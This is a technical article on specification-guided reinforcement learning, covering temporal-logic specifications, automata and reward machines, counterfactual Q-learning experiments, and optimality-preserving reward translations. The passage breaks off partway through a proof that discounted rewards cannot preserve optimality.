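# Specification-guided reinforcement learning: compiling, shaping and decomposing logical tasks

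## Rewards, specifications and the learning problem

Specification-guided reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, from a logical description of its task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Someone has to write the function that produces these rewards. In specification-guided reinforcement learning, they instead write a logical formula, such as "eventually reach the loading bay, and never touch an obstacle", and the algorithm searches for the behaviour most likely to make the formula true. The subject combines two older ones, reinforcement learning and formal methods. Formal methods is the part of computer science that deals with proving that programs meet their requirements.

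### Environments, policies and rewards

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, an initial distribution η that gives the probability of starting in each state, and a transition function T. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For any fixed s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. "Markov" means that they don't depend on anything that happened before s.

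*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), uses an example with four states. The agent starts in s₀ and its task is to reach s₁. Action a₁ leads to s₁ or to a dead end, s₃, with probability one half each. Action a₂ leads to a waiting state, s₂, from which every action moves the agent to s₁ with some small probability ε and otherwise leaves it in s₂. Once in s₁ or s₃, the agent stays there forever.

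A run is the finite or infinite sequence of states and actions produced as the agent acts. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind depends only on the current state. Bansal's 2022 keynote paper, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, defines policies more broadly, allowing the choice to depend on the whole run so far and to be random. Under either definition, a policy and an MDP together determine a probability distribution over runs.

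If T were known, classical algorithms such as value iteration could compute the best policy without trial and error. Reinforcement learning assumes T is unknown. The learner knows the states, the actions and the initial distribution, and it has access to a simulator with two functions. reset() puts the environment in an initial state drawn from η, and step(a) carries out action a and returns the next state, drawn according to T. The simulator can be a computer program or the physical robot. A learner that tries a₁ from s₀ a hundred times will see s₁ about fifty times. From such samples, an algorithm either estimates T or learns good actions without estimating it.

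In the traditional setting the task enters as a reward function r(s, a), which assigns a number to each pair of state and action. For the small example one might set r to 1 in s₁ and to 0 everywhere else. Because an infinite run can collect infinitely many rewards, most algorithms maximise a discounted sum,

J(π) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ),

where π is the policy, E stands for the expected value, rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy that takes a₁ reaches s₁ half the time and then collects γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so its value is γ/(2(1 − γ)), or 4.5 when γ is 0.9. If the task has a fixed length of H steps, the algorithm can maximise the plain sum of the first H rewards.

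### The case against hand-written rewards

Reaching s₁ is easy to reward. In a 2026 Communications of the ACM article with the same title as their tutorial, Alur, Bansal, Bastani and Jothimurugan consider a harder case, a robot that sorts boxes in a warehouse. The designer must decide whether to reward the robot after every box or only after several, and how much to deduct for a misplaced box or a collision. The robot may never move if the reward for avoiding obstacles is too large, or take dangerous shortcuts if the reward for delivering boxes is too large. The reward may also need extra variables, such as a record of which rooms still have boxes in them.

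According to the article, reward engineering, the craft of tuning such functions, conflates task specification (what the agent should do) with reward shaping (which rewards will best guide it there). One of the article's examples of useful guidance is a reward equal to minus the robot's distance from its goal. This reward mixes the two because it defines the task as keeping the total of those distances small, when the designer only wants it to steer the robot towards the goal. Even as guidance it is only roughly right, since a robot behind a wall may first have to move away from the goal. When a robot trained on this reward misbehaves, the designer cannot easily tell whether the reward described the wrong task or described the right one unhelpfully.

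A formula defines success separately from the rewards that guide learning, so choosing those rewards becomes a technical task that an algorithm can do. The formula also provides a way to evaluate the policy that does not depend on the training method. Bansal notes that logical specifications make a learned policy easier to test and verify. For example, one can run the policy a thousand times and count the runs that satisfy the formula, whatever rewards the algorithm used in training.

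The user still has to supply the right formula, and a formula can be wrong just as a reward can. According to the article in Communications of the ACM, the approach also adds little when the task has little or no logical structure. If the robot only has to reach one region that is hard to get to, a reward expresses the task well, and the difficulty is in driving there.

Some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the robot starts in region A and must visit region X, return to A, and then visit region E. The reward should be higher in X than in E before the robot visits X, and higher in E than in X afterwards. But r(s, a) does not depend on where the robot has been, so it gives the same value for a state and action before and after the visit.

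A toy version of the warehouse with only three locations shows the failure exactly. Each move takes one step: from A the robot can go to X or E, and from either of those only back to A. The route A, X, A, E, A completes the task and the route A, E, A, X, A does not. Yet both routes consist of the same four moves in a different order, so their total rewards are equal for any function r. Discounting makes the order matter, but it does not solve the problem. By a textbook result, every discounted problem with finitely many states and actions has a best policy that always takes the same action in a given state. In the toy warehouse, such a policy goes from A to X every time, or from A to E every time, and so never finishes. A policy with one bit of memory, which records whether the robot has visited X, can finish every time. The usual remedy is therefore to add memory to the state, for instance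 with a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks events and outputs rewards.

### Labels, temporal logic and satisfaction probability

A formula refers to the environment through atomic propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a state, such as "the robot is in region X". A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions that hold there, so every run produces a sequence of labels. For example, a robot that starts in A, crosses an unmarked corridor and enters X produces {A}, { }, {X}. Bansal notes that a formula over labels applies to any environment with the same propositions, whereas a reward function makes sense only for one particular set of states and actions.

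The best-known language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It takes the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) and adds operators about time, whose meanings Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, set out as follows:

- Next p: p is true at the next step.
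- Eventually p: p is true now or at some later step.
- Always p: p is true now and at every later step.
- p Until q: q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.

"Reach the goal g and never touch an obstacle o" becomes Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The operators also nest. Always Eventually p is true of a run if p still lies ahead at every point, in other words if p recurs infinitely often. Eventually Always p is a different requirement: from some point on, p must hold for good. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to each of two offices, must never be in the conference room while it is occupied, and must visit the break room at least once. In LTL that is

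Always Eventually Office1 ∧ Always Eventually Office2 ∧ Always (Busy ⇒ ¬Conference) ∧ Eventually Break.

A specification φ is a formula of this kind, and each run either satisfies it or does not. The satisfaction probability of a policy π, written J^φ(π), is the probability that a run produced by π satisfies φ. In the four-state example, with φ = Eventually s₁, the policy that takes a₁ satisfies φ with probability 0.5. The policy that takes a₂ satisfies it with probability 1, because the probability of remaining in s₂ for k steps is (1 − ε)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows.

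The learning problem is to find a policy π* that maximises J^φ(π), given a specification φ and a simulator for an MDP with unknown T. The maximum need not be 1. If a₂ were not available in the example, the optimal policy would succeed only half the time. A policy that reaches s₁ after a million steps is as good as one that reaches it after two, so maximising a discounted reward can lead to a different policy from maximising J^φ.

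### The warehouse task in SPECTRL

The running example, taken from Communications of the ACM, is a robot that moves through a warehouse of connected rooms. Its state is its position (x, y) and its action is a velocity, so there are infinitely many states and actions. The robot starts at a random point in region A. It must first visit either region X or region E, then region C, without ever entering the obstacle region O.

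The article writes this task in SPECTRL, a small specification language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in 2019. SPECTRL has four constructs. Take a finite run with states s₀, …, sₜ, and let p be a predicate, which is to say a set of states:

- Eventually p is true of the run if at least one of its states is in p.
- φ Ensuring p is true if φ is true of the run and every one of its states is in p.
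- φ₁; φ₂ is true if the run splits into two consecutive pieces, the first satisfying φ₁ and the second φ₂.
- φ₁ or φ₂ is true if the run satisfies at least one of the two.

The warehouse task is then

((Eventually X or Eventually E); Eventually C) Ensuring ¬O.

Each run below lists only the regions the robot passes through. The run A, X, C satisfies this formula. So does A, E, X, C, because visiting E completes the first part and passing through X afterwards is allowed. The run A, C, X fails because C has to come after X or E. Any run that enters O also fails.

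Sequencing is more permissive than it may look. "Visit X, return to A, then visit E" is Eventually X; Eventually A; Eventually E, and a robot that wanders through E on its way to X can still satisfy it, as long as it comes back to E at the end. A user who objects to the early visit has to write (Eventually X Ensuring ¬E) for the first leg. The reach of Ensuring also deserves a second look. On a finite run it covers every state, including those after the robot has arrived at C. But the tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues counts an infinite run as satisfying a SPECTRL formula if some finite beginning of it does, so on an infinite run a collision after the arrival no longer matters. The similar LTL formula

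Eventually ((X ∨ E) ∧ Next Eventually C) ∧ Always ¬O,

where ∨ means "or", forbids collisions forever.

The warehouse has no direct path from E to C, so a robot that goes to E first may struggle to complete the task, even though X and E play identical parts in the formula. The formula doesn't describe the layout and the learner doesn't know T, so the learner can discover this only by trying. Bansal describes a nine-room environment with the same problem. Algorithms that relied on a compiled reward learned to reach the wrong intermediate region there, because no obstacle stood in front of it, and then had no direct path to the final region.

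### Finite and infinite horizons

A specification has a finite horizon if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. The warehouse task with a limit of H steps is an example. In the Communications of the ACM article, Eventually in SPECTRL means "within H steps". A specification has an infinite horizon if no such H exists. For example, the office robot must keep returning to both offices, and no finite number of steps can show that it will always do so.

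Much simpler formulas also fall on the infinite side. No finite run can refute eventually C when it has no deadline, because a robot that has not reached C after a million steps might reach it on the next. Conversely, a collision refutes always ¬O at once, but no finite run can confirm it.

The choice of a deadline can change which policy is best. In the four-state example, let ε be 0.01. With no deadline, a₂ is optimal because it succeeds with probability 1. With a deadline of H steps, a₂ gets H − 1 chances to leave the waiting state, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^(H−1). For H = 50 this is about 0.39, which is worse than the 0.5 achieved by a₁. The action a₂ is better only when H is at least 70. In practice a deadline is often acceptable, because a warehouse has limited use for a robot that is only guaranteed to deliver the box eventually. But the deadline is part of the task,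 and the user needs some idea of how long the task takes in order to choose it.

### Origins and main families of methods

The idea of deriving behaviour from a logical requirement is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. Manganaris and colleagues trace it to Alonzo Church's work on digital circuits in the early 1960s, and then to reactive synthesis, which Pnueli and Roni Rosner developed in the late 1980s for programs that respond continually to their environment. By 2009 Hadas Kress-Gazit and colleagues had applied such techniques to robot controllers. These methods construct a correct controller from a model of the environment, so they need a reasonably accurate model. Learning methods that don't need one appeared in the 2010s. Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu published an algorithm with finite-sample guarantees for temporal logic in 2014, Derya Aksaray and colleagues adapted the standard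 Q-learning algorithm to a logic of real-valued signals in 2016, and Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta derived rewards from temporal logic formulas in 2017. The web page of the *AAAI Tutorial on Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, which Alur, Bansal, Bastani and Jothimurugan gave in 2023, describes research scattered across conferences on formal methods, artificial intelligence, machine learning and robotics. Their written tutorial of 2025 and the article of February 2026 gather the main results.

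The oldest family of methods compiles the specification into a reward, often through an automaton or a reward machine, and passes it to a standard learning algorithm. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposes reward machines for this purpose. A second family makes the compiled reward denser, so that the agent gets some signal before it completes the whole task. Compositional methods, such as the DiRL algorithm in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), split the specification into subtasks, learn a policy for each and plan a route through them. Shielding, reviewed in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), takes the safety requirement out of the reward and enforces it while the agent runs by blocking actions that could violate it. Multi-task methods train a single policy that takes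 the specification as an input and is meant to also carry out formulas not seen in training.

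## Automata and reward machines as task memory

In the toy warehouse, the task "visit X, return to A, then visit E" needs only one bit of memory, which a designer can add to the state by hand. In longer tasks, what the robot has to remember is less obvious, but a program can work it out by translating the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of a run and tracks progress on the task. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure: translate the specification into an automaton, combine it with the environment, attach rewards to the transitions of the combined system, and run a standard algorithm such as Q-learning.

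### From a formula to an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and label. It reads the labels of a finite run one at a time and accepts the run if it is in an accepting state at the end. The warehouse task is the formula

Eventually (X ∧ Eventually (A ∧ Eventually E)),

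and four states are enough for it. Each one corresponds to what remains to be done:

- u₀: the whole task remains. The label X leads to u₁, and any other label leaves the automaton in u₀.
- u₁: the robot has visited X and must return to A. The label A leads to u₂.
- u₂: the robot is back from X and must visit E. The label E leads to u₃.
- u₃: the task is complete. This is the accepting state, and no label leads out of it.

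Suppose that the robot earns 1 when the automaton enters u₃ and 0 at every other step, and that the episode ends there. In the toy warehouse, where every route between X and E passes through A, a robot that first goes the wrong way produces this run:

| Move | Automaton | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to E | stays in u₀ | 0 |
| E to A | stays in u₀ | 0 |
| A to X | u₀ to u₁ | 0 |
| X to A | u₁ to u₂ | 0 |
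| A to E | u₂ to u₃ | 1 |

The move from A to E occurs twice, earning 0 the first time and 1 the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the run has a discounted return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, compared with 0.9² = 0.81 for the direct route A, X, A, E.

### The product MDP

The product MDP adds the automaton's state to the environment's. Its states are pairs (s, u), its actions are the same as before, and if δ is the automaton's transition function, its transition probabilities are

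T′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = T(s, a, s′) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment still moves at random, and the automaton updates deterministically in response. The toy warehouse has three locations and the automaton has four states, which makes twelve pairs, but only six can occur in an episode. The best policy goes to X from (A, u₀) and to E from (A, u₂). It depends only on the current pair, so an ordinary learning algorithm can find it.

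The formula for T′ contains T, which the learner does not know, but a program can still simulate the product using only the environment's simulator. Its reset() resets the environment and puts the automaton in u₀. Its step(a) takes action a in the environment, reads the label of the new state, moves the automaton accordingly and returns the new pair of states with its reward. Alur and colleagues treat the product as the simplest example of a sampling-based reduction, their term for a translation between learning problems that works for every T and does not require knowledge of T.

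### Reward machines

A deterministic automaton gives one verdict per run, whereas a learning algorithm needs a number after every step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced a machine whose output is the reward itself. In the notation of Alur and colleagues, a reward machine is a tuple (U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ):

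- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the initial one.
- δᵤ is the state transition function. It gives the next machine state from the current one and the environment state just reached, usually by way of its label.
- δᵣ is the reward function. It assigns to each machine state u an ordinary reward function, so that a step from s to s′ by action a earns δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′).

For the warehouse task, U is the set of four states listed above, and δᵤ gives the transitions listed there. The reward function δᵣ(u₂) returns 1 for a step that ends in E and 0 for any other step. The reward functions of the other states always return 0.

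A reward machine can express tasks that have no accepting state. One 2018 example is a patrol through locations A, B, C and D, where the machine has four states in a loop and gives a reward of 1 each time the agent reaches D. The warehouse robot would repeat its rounds indefinitely if the transition from u₂ on label E led back to u₀ and gave a reward of 1. A reward machine can also give different rewards for different achievements, or subtract a small amount for every forceful movement.

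Camacho and colleagues give the general construction of a reward machine from acceptors. The user writes a list of formulas, each with a reward. The machine runs the automata for all the formulas in parallel and, after each step, adds up the rewards for the formulas that the run so far satisfies. This rewards the warehouse robot again at every step after it finishes, because every longer run still satisfies the formula. To prevent this, the user can either end the episode, as in the table, or write a formula that is true only at the moment of completion. Camacho and colleagues do the latter in a coffee-delivery example, adding a clause that, once the agent has got the coffee, allows it to be in the office only at the last step.

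Like finite automata, reward machines can distinguish between two histories only if a regular expression can, so they cannot count without an upper bound. For example, they cannot express the task "make as many deliveries to E as to X, however many that is".

### One Q-function per machine state

Any learning algorithm can run on the product MDP, but it then learns about each machine state separately. Because the agent has the machine, it could also work out what reward and next machine state the same step would have produced from any other machine state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to use knowledge of the machine.

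They build mainly on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. On the product MDP, Q-learning keeps one estimate for each combination of s, u and a.

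Suppose all estimates in the toy warehouse start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and the robot first goes from A to E. The machine stays in u₀ and gives no reward, so ordinary Q-learning changes nothing. But the agent can compute that the same move would have completed the task in u₂, so it raises its estimate for "go from A to E in u₂" from 0 to 0.5. If the robot then goes back to A, on to X, and back to A, the last move takes the machine from u₁ to u₂, and the estimate for that move in u₁ rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. The robot has begun to learn the last two legs of the task before receiving any reward.

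Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step, the agent uses δᵤ and δᵣ to generate one experience for every machine state, and learns from all of them. The warehouse responds to a move in the same way whatever state the machine is in, so each generated experience has the right probability. When the estimates are stored in a table, the standard proof for Q-learning therefore still applies, and CRM converges to an optimal policy for the machine's rewards if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. CRM needs an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen.

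The 2018 paper presented the same idea as Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. After a step from s to s′, it moves every qᵤ(s, a) towards

δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + γ max q₍ᵤ′₎(s′, a′),

where u′ is the machine state that follows u. With tables, QRM and CRM perform identical updates. With neural networks they differ, because QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input.

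The machine can also supply intermediate rewards. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, for any function Φ of the state, does not change which policies are optimal. Camacho and colleagues compute Φ from the machine alone. They treat the machine as a small environment in which the agent can choose each label freely, and set Φ for each machine state to minus the best value obtainable from it. In the warehouse task, the best values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in u₀, u₁ and u₂. The added reward for a step that makes no progress is then 0.081 in u₀, 0.09 in u₁ and 0.1 in u₂, so the agent has some reason to move on before it has ever finished the task. A side effect is that the added reward can be large when the agent fails, because all final states must have the same Φ. In the coffee task, an agent that fails by stepping on a fragile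 decoration collects a one-off reward of 0.9 or 1.

### The experiments of 2018 to 2020

In 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM in three simulated worlds. The first was an office grid with four tasks, such as bringing coffee to a desk without stepping on decorations. The second was a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, with ten tasks such as making a bridge out of wood and iron. The third, the water world, had continuous positions and velocities, and the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in ten prescribed patterns. The agent took the tasks in turn, but QRM used each step to update the Q-functions of all of them, so an agent that passed the office while patrolling also learned something about deliveries.

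Over 30 trials in the office environment, QRM quickly learned optimal policies for all four tasks, while ordinary Q-learning on the product had not found an optimal policy after 50,000 steps. Hierarchical methods, which learn a short policy for each event and then choose among them, learned about as fast as QRM but converged to worse policies, which went to the nearest coffee machine even when another was on a better route to the office. QRM also outperformed the other methods on ten random Minecraft-like maps and, with neural networks, in the water world.

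The 2020 paper repeated these comparisons for CRM, with 60 trials in the office, and added HalfCheetah, a running robot with six joints. In one task the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Averaged over 20 runs, CRM completed nine laps by the end of training. A hierarchical method that learned one policy per transition of the machine completed about six, because it reached each turning point at full speed and overshot. DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, was no better than random on the plain product after 30 million steps.

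Another HalfCheetah task was designed to be hard for CRM. The robot had to pass a chain of points and received a reward only at the last one, F. Replaying a step in other machine states rarely helps in this task, because no state gives a reward until the robot reaches F. The hierarchical method reached F in under 90 steps. CRM reached it in 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable overall. CRM's advantage therefore depends on the agent happening to complete one part of a task while attempting another.

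The additional updates also take computing time. A training run on all ten water-world tasks took 23.4 hours with CRM and 3.1 hours without it, and a run on the Minecraft-like maps took 49 minutes with CRM and 1.3 minutes without it. The updates can run in parallel, so better hardware reduces the difference. Intermediate rewards computed from the reward machine helped Q-learning and CRM on the grids but not in the continuous worlds. Camacho and colleagues had already found the same pattern with QRM in 2019.

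### Languages that translate into reward machines

Writing a reward machine state by state is tedious, so Camacho and colleagues propose specifying tasks in other languages and compiling them all into reward machines. A program translates a formula into a deterministic automaton and the automaton into a reward machine. The same learning algorithm can then be used for every language.

The most widely used of these languages is linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf). It has the same syntax as LTL, but its formulas describe runs that end, which changes what some of them mean. For example, Always Eventually Office1 is true exactly when the robot is in the first office at the last step, since nothing comes later. The office robot's requirement to keep returning to both offices would therefore be impossible to satisfy, because the robot would have to be in both at the last step. For tasks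 that do end, LTLf is convenient because every formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton.

Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove attached rewards to temporal formulas in 1996, using a logic whose formulas refer to the present and past steps. Ronen Brafman, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Fabio Patrizi did so in 2018 with LTLf and linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf). LDLf is harder to read than LTLf but can describe everything that a finite automaton can. LTLf has no formula for some of these properties, such as "the robot is in A at every second step" with no condition on the steps between. According to Camacho and colleagues, these earlier approaches evaluated formulas directly on the environment's states, which had to consist of true-or-false variables. A separate labelling function removes that restriction and also lets formulas refer to actions.

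Camacho and colleagues also list regular expressions and parts of the programming language Golog and the specification language TLA+ as sources of reward machines. An ordinary LTL formula qualifies if every run that satisfies it can be recognized after finitely many steps, as with "eventually reach C", or if every run that violates it can be, as with "never touch an obstacle". Formulas about what happens infinitely often require other automata, such as limit-deterministic Büchi automata, and other rewards.

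### The size of the automaton

In the worst case, the number of states in the deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the length n of the formula. It can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4.3 billion for n = 5. A translator typically begins with a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label. Its states are sets of subformulas, so there can be about 2ⁿ of them. Each state of the deterministic automaton represents a set of states that the nondeterministic one might be in, and 2ⁿ states have 2 to the power 2ⁿ subsets.

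Typical robot tasks stay far below this bound. A sequence of k visits needs k + 1 states, as in the warehouse task. Visiting k regions in any order needs 2ᵏ states, or 1,024 for ten regions, because the automaton must record which regions the robot has already visited. Combining formulas multiplies the sizes, so three automata with ten states each can produce a reward machine with 1,000. Camacho and colleagues note that existing translation tools work well in practice. But each machine state also adds estimates to learn and, in CRM, one more update per step. For very large machines, the 2018 paper suggests updating a random subset of the Q-functions.

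### First-order conditions

An automaton reads true-or-false labels, so someone has to write the code that decides, for example, how close to a box the robot must be to count as having reached it. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, move such conditions into the formula. They use an extension of LTLf in which first-order formulas, with variables, arithmetic and quantifiers, replace the atomic propositions. Their example is a warehouse robot that must reach a particular box of limited weight:

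(x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r² ∧ id = H123 ∧ weight < 10,

where (xₒ, yₒ) is the position of the box. At every step an SMT solver, a general-purpose program for deciding formulas of this type, works out which conditions hold. It takes the place of a hand-written labelling function.

The full logic is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine for every formula whether some run satisfies it. Olivieri and colleagues avoid this by removing the operators that compare a variable's present value with its next one. In the remaining logic, the temporal part does not itself cause undecidability, and a program can replace each condition with a letter, translate the resulting LTLf formula into an automaton and form the product as usual. The formulas are therefore more expressive, but the automaton is no smaller.

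Because the formula contains the goal's coordinates, it is easy to apply hindsight experience replay, a 2017 technique for tasks with rare rewards. It relabels a run that missed its goal as though the place where it ended had been the goal, so that the agent has a success to learn from. Olivieri and colleagues combine this with CRM by copying each run once for every automaton state and then relabeling the goals of the original and the copies.

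They compared the combination with each technique alone and with plain DDPG, over 20 runs per task. Only the combination learned the hardest of four tasks with a simulated car, in which the agent had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a given spot at the right angle. In three tasks with a two-jointed robot arm, no method clearly had the highest success rate, but the combination learned faster in two of them.

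### Learning progress without an automaton

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) trains two neural networks instead of using an automaton. The predictor takes the whole run so far as input and estimates the probability that the run will satisfy the specification under the current policy. The actor chooses the action from the current state and the predictor's internal features, which replace the automaton state. Training requires only a program that checks whether a run satisfied the specification.

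Different stages of a task usually have different chances of success. A robot at A that has already visited X is more likely to finish than one that has not, so a good predictor has to distinguish the two. The theorem assumes that some deterministic automaton for the task exists, even if nobody constructs it, and that the predictor's error is at most ε. It also assumes that, at any given environment state, the success probabilities of any two automaton states differ by more than 4ε. Under these assumptions, the prediction identifies the automaton state, and some policy based on the features is optimal. The last assumption is demanding because a robot that never completes the task has a success probability of zero at every stage, so early in training there may be nothing for the predictor to distinguish. The theorem also does not show that training will find the optimal policy.

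Brozovich and colleagues tested Actor-Predictor on a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep visiting two landmarks, go to a third whenever it had entered a fourth, and avoid both a forbidden area and another robot. Over five training runs, Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.0905, compared with 0.0724 for CyclER and 0.0566 for LCER, which both had access to the automaton and varied much more between runs. Actor-Predictor was the slowest to converge because it received no intermediate rewards. A linear classifier could recover the true automaton state from the predictor's internal state with over 99% accuracy, which supports the theory in this case.

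They also chose a task that no finite automaton can represent. On a grid, the agent had to run one errand n times and then another exactly n times, for a reward of n. Four of the five training runs reached n = 9 and the fifth stopped at n = 1, for an average of about 7.4. CyclER, which worked with an automaton cut off at n = 15, reached 2.

The size of the automaton probably does not explain this gap, because the truncated version had only 137 states. Much of the gain seems to come from how Actor-Predictor trains its actor. It weights runs exponentially by their reward, so rare good runs count for much more. When Brozovich and colleagues reduced this weighting, the average reward fell to 1, the same as for GRPO, a standard algorithm they ran without the weighting. The choice of network mattered just as much. The predictor was a Mamba model, a recent type of sequence network, and replacing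 it with a Transformer or an older LSTM network lowered the average reward to 0.2 or less.

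## When a compiled reward has the same best policy as the specification

Reward compilation is useful only if the policy that earns the most reward is also the policy most likely to carry out the task. These policies can differ even when the reward seems to match the formula. For example, a robot that receives a discounted reward of 1 for reaching its goal may choose a fast route that could fail over a slow route that is certain to succeed, even though the formula "eventually reach the goal" has no time limit.

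### Optimality-preserving translations

In Alur and colleagues' definition, a translation computes a reward specification φ′ from the states S, the actions A, the initial state, the labelling function L and the specification φ. φ′ consists of a reward function or a reward machine, and a rule for adding up the rewards. The translation is optimality-preserving if, for every transition function T, every policy that is optimal for φ′ is also optimal for φ.

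The learner does not know T, so the reward must be compiled without it. A single reward therefore has to be right for every environment with the given states, actions and labels. Someone who knew T could compute the best policy and reward the agent for following it.

Every policy that is optimal for the reward must also be optimal for the specification, but the converse need not hold. The reward may favour some of the best policies over others, such as the faster of two policies that both succeed with probability 1, but it must not let a worse policy tie with a best one. A reward of 0 at every step fails because it makes all policies optimal.

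### Tasks with a deadline

If the first H steps of a run determine whether it satisfies φ, a simple translation preserves optimality. The agent receives 1 after H steps if the run satisfies φ, and 0 at all other times. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove this in one line. The total reward of a run is 1 if the run satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total reward of a policy π is its satisfaction probability J^φ(π). The two objectives therefore have the same maximisers, whatever T is. Discounting doesn't change the maximisers, because it multiplies the value of every policy by γ^(H−1).

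A standard algorithm can learn from this reward on the product MDP if the state also includes a step counter. The counter determines when to give the reward, and the best action can depend on it too. For example, a robot with three steps left may need to take a risky shortcut that it should avoid with fifty steps left. With a deadline of 100 steps, the counter creates up to 100 copies of each product state.

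When rewards are discounted, their timing can change which policy is best. In the four-state example, a₁ reaches the goal s₁ at once or never, with probability one half each, while a₂ leads to a waiting state that the agent leaves for s₁ with probability ε per step. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, a₂ meets the deadline with probability 0.63 and is the better choice. But if the agent receives its reward on arrival and γ is 0.9, a₁ has a value of 0.5 and a₂ only about 0.08. Giving the reward at step 100 restores the right order, but it multiplies both probabilities by 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003, so the undiscounted sum is usually more practical. The reward machine for the toy warehouse also gives its reward on completion, which is harmless there only because every move is deterministic.

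### Tasks without a deadline

Without the deadline, φ is Eventually s₁, and a₂ is the better choice for every positive ε because it is certain to reach s₁ eventually. With a reward of 1 for every step in s₁ and 0 elsewhere, the value of a₁ is still γ/(2(1 − γ)).

To find the value of a₂, let V be the expected discounted reward from the waiting state. The state s₁ is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A step in the waiting state earns nothing and leads to s₁ with probability ε or back to the waiting state with probability 1 − ε, so

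V = γ(ε/(1 − γ) + (1 − ε)V), which gives V = γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)).

The agent spends one step in s₀ first, so the value of a₂ is γV = γ²ε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)). Dividing both values by γ/(1 − γ) shows that a₁ has the higher value when 1/2 > γε/(1 − γ + γε). This simplifies to

ε < (1 − γ)/γ.

Below this threshold the reward favours the policy that fails half the time. The values for ε = 0.001 are:

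| Discount factor γ | Threshold for ε | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 49.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.001001 | 499.5 | 499.3 |
| 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 999.5 | 1,332.4 |

With ε = 0.001, the agent waits 1,000 steps on average. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004 of an immediate one, so the certain success hardly counts.

The last row of the table shows that a higher discount factor solves the problem for this particular ε. In general, γ has to be greater than 1/(1 + ε). But the designer has to choose γ without knowing ε, and any γ below 1 fails when ε is small enough. Several constructions for LTL have the same weakness. They are correct once some parameter is large enough, but how large depends on T.

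### The impossibility theorem for discounted rewards

A more elaborate reward might seem to offer a way out, perhaps one that pays the agent for waiting patiently. Alur and colleagues prove that none exists. For the specification "eventually b", they give states, actions and labels for which every discounted reward machine has the wrong optimal policy under some transition function. Their proof never uses the fact that the machine has finitely many states, so it also covers rewards that depend on the entire history of the run. It rests on these premises:

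- The task has no deadline.
- The designer fixes the reward and a discount factor below 1 before knowing T.
- The rewards are bounded. This is automatic for a reward machine over finitely many states and actions, and for history-dependent rewards the theorem assumes values between 0 and 1. Without the bound the theorem would be false, because a single reward of γ^(−t) for first reaching b at step t cancels the discount exactly.
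- The translation changes only the specification and leaves the environment as it is.

The proof uses the four-state environment again, with adjustable probabilities. Action a₁ now reaches s₁ with probability p and the dead end otherwise.

1. Set p to 1 and ε to 0. Then a₁ always succeeds and a₂ never does, so the reward must give a higher total to the run that goes to s₁ and stays there than to the run that waits forever. Let d be the difference.
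2. Since no reward exceeds 1, all the rewards after step t are together worth at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). Choose t large enough to make this at most d/2. For d = 1 and γ = 0.99, t = 528 is enough.
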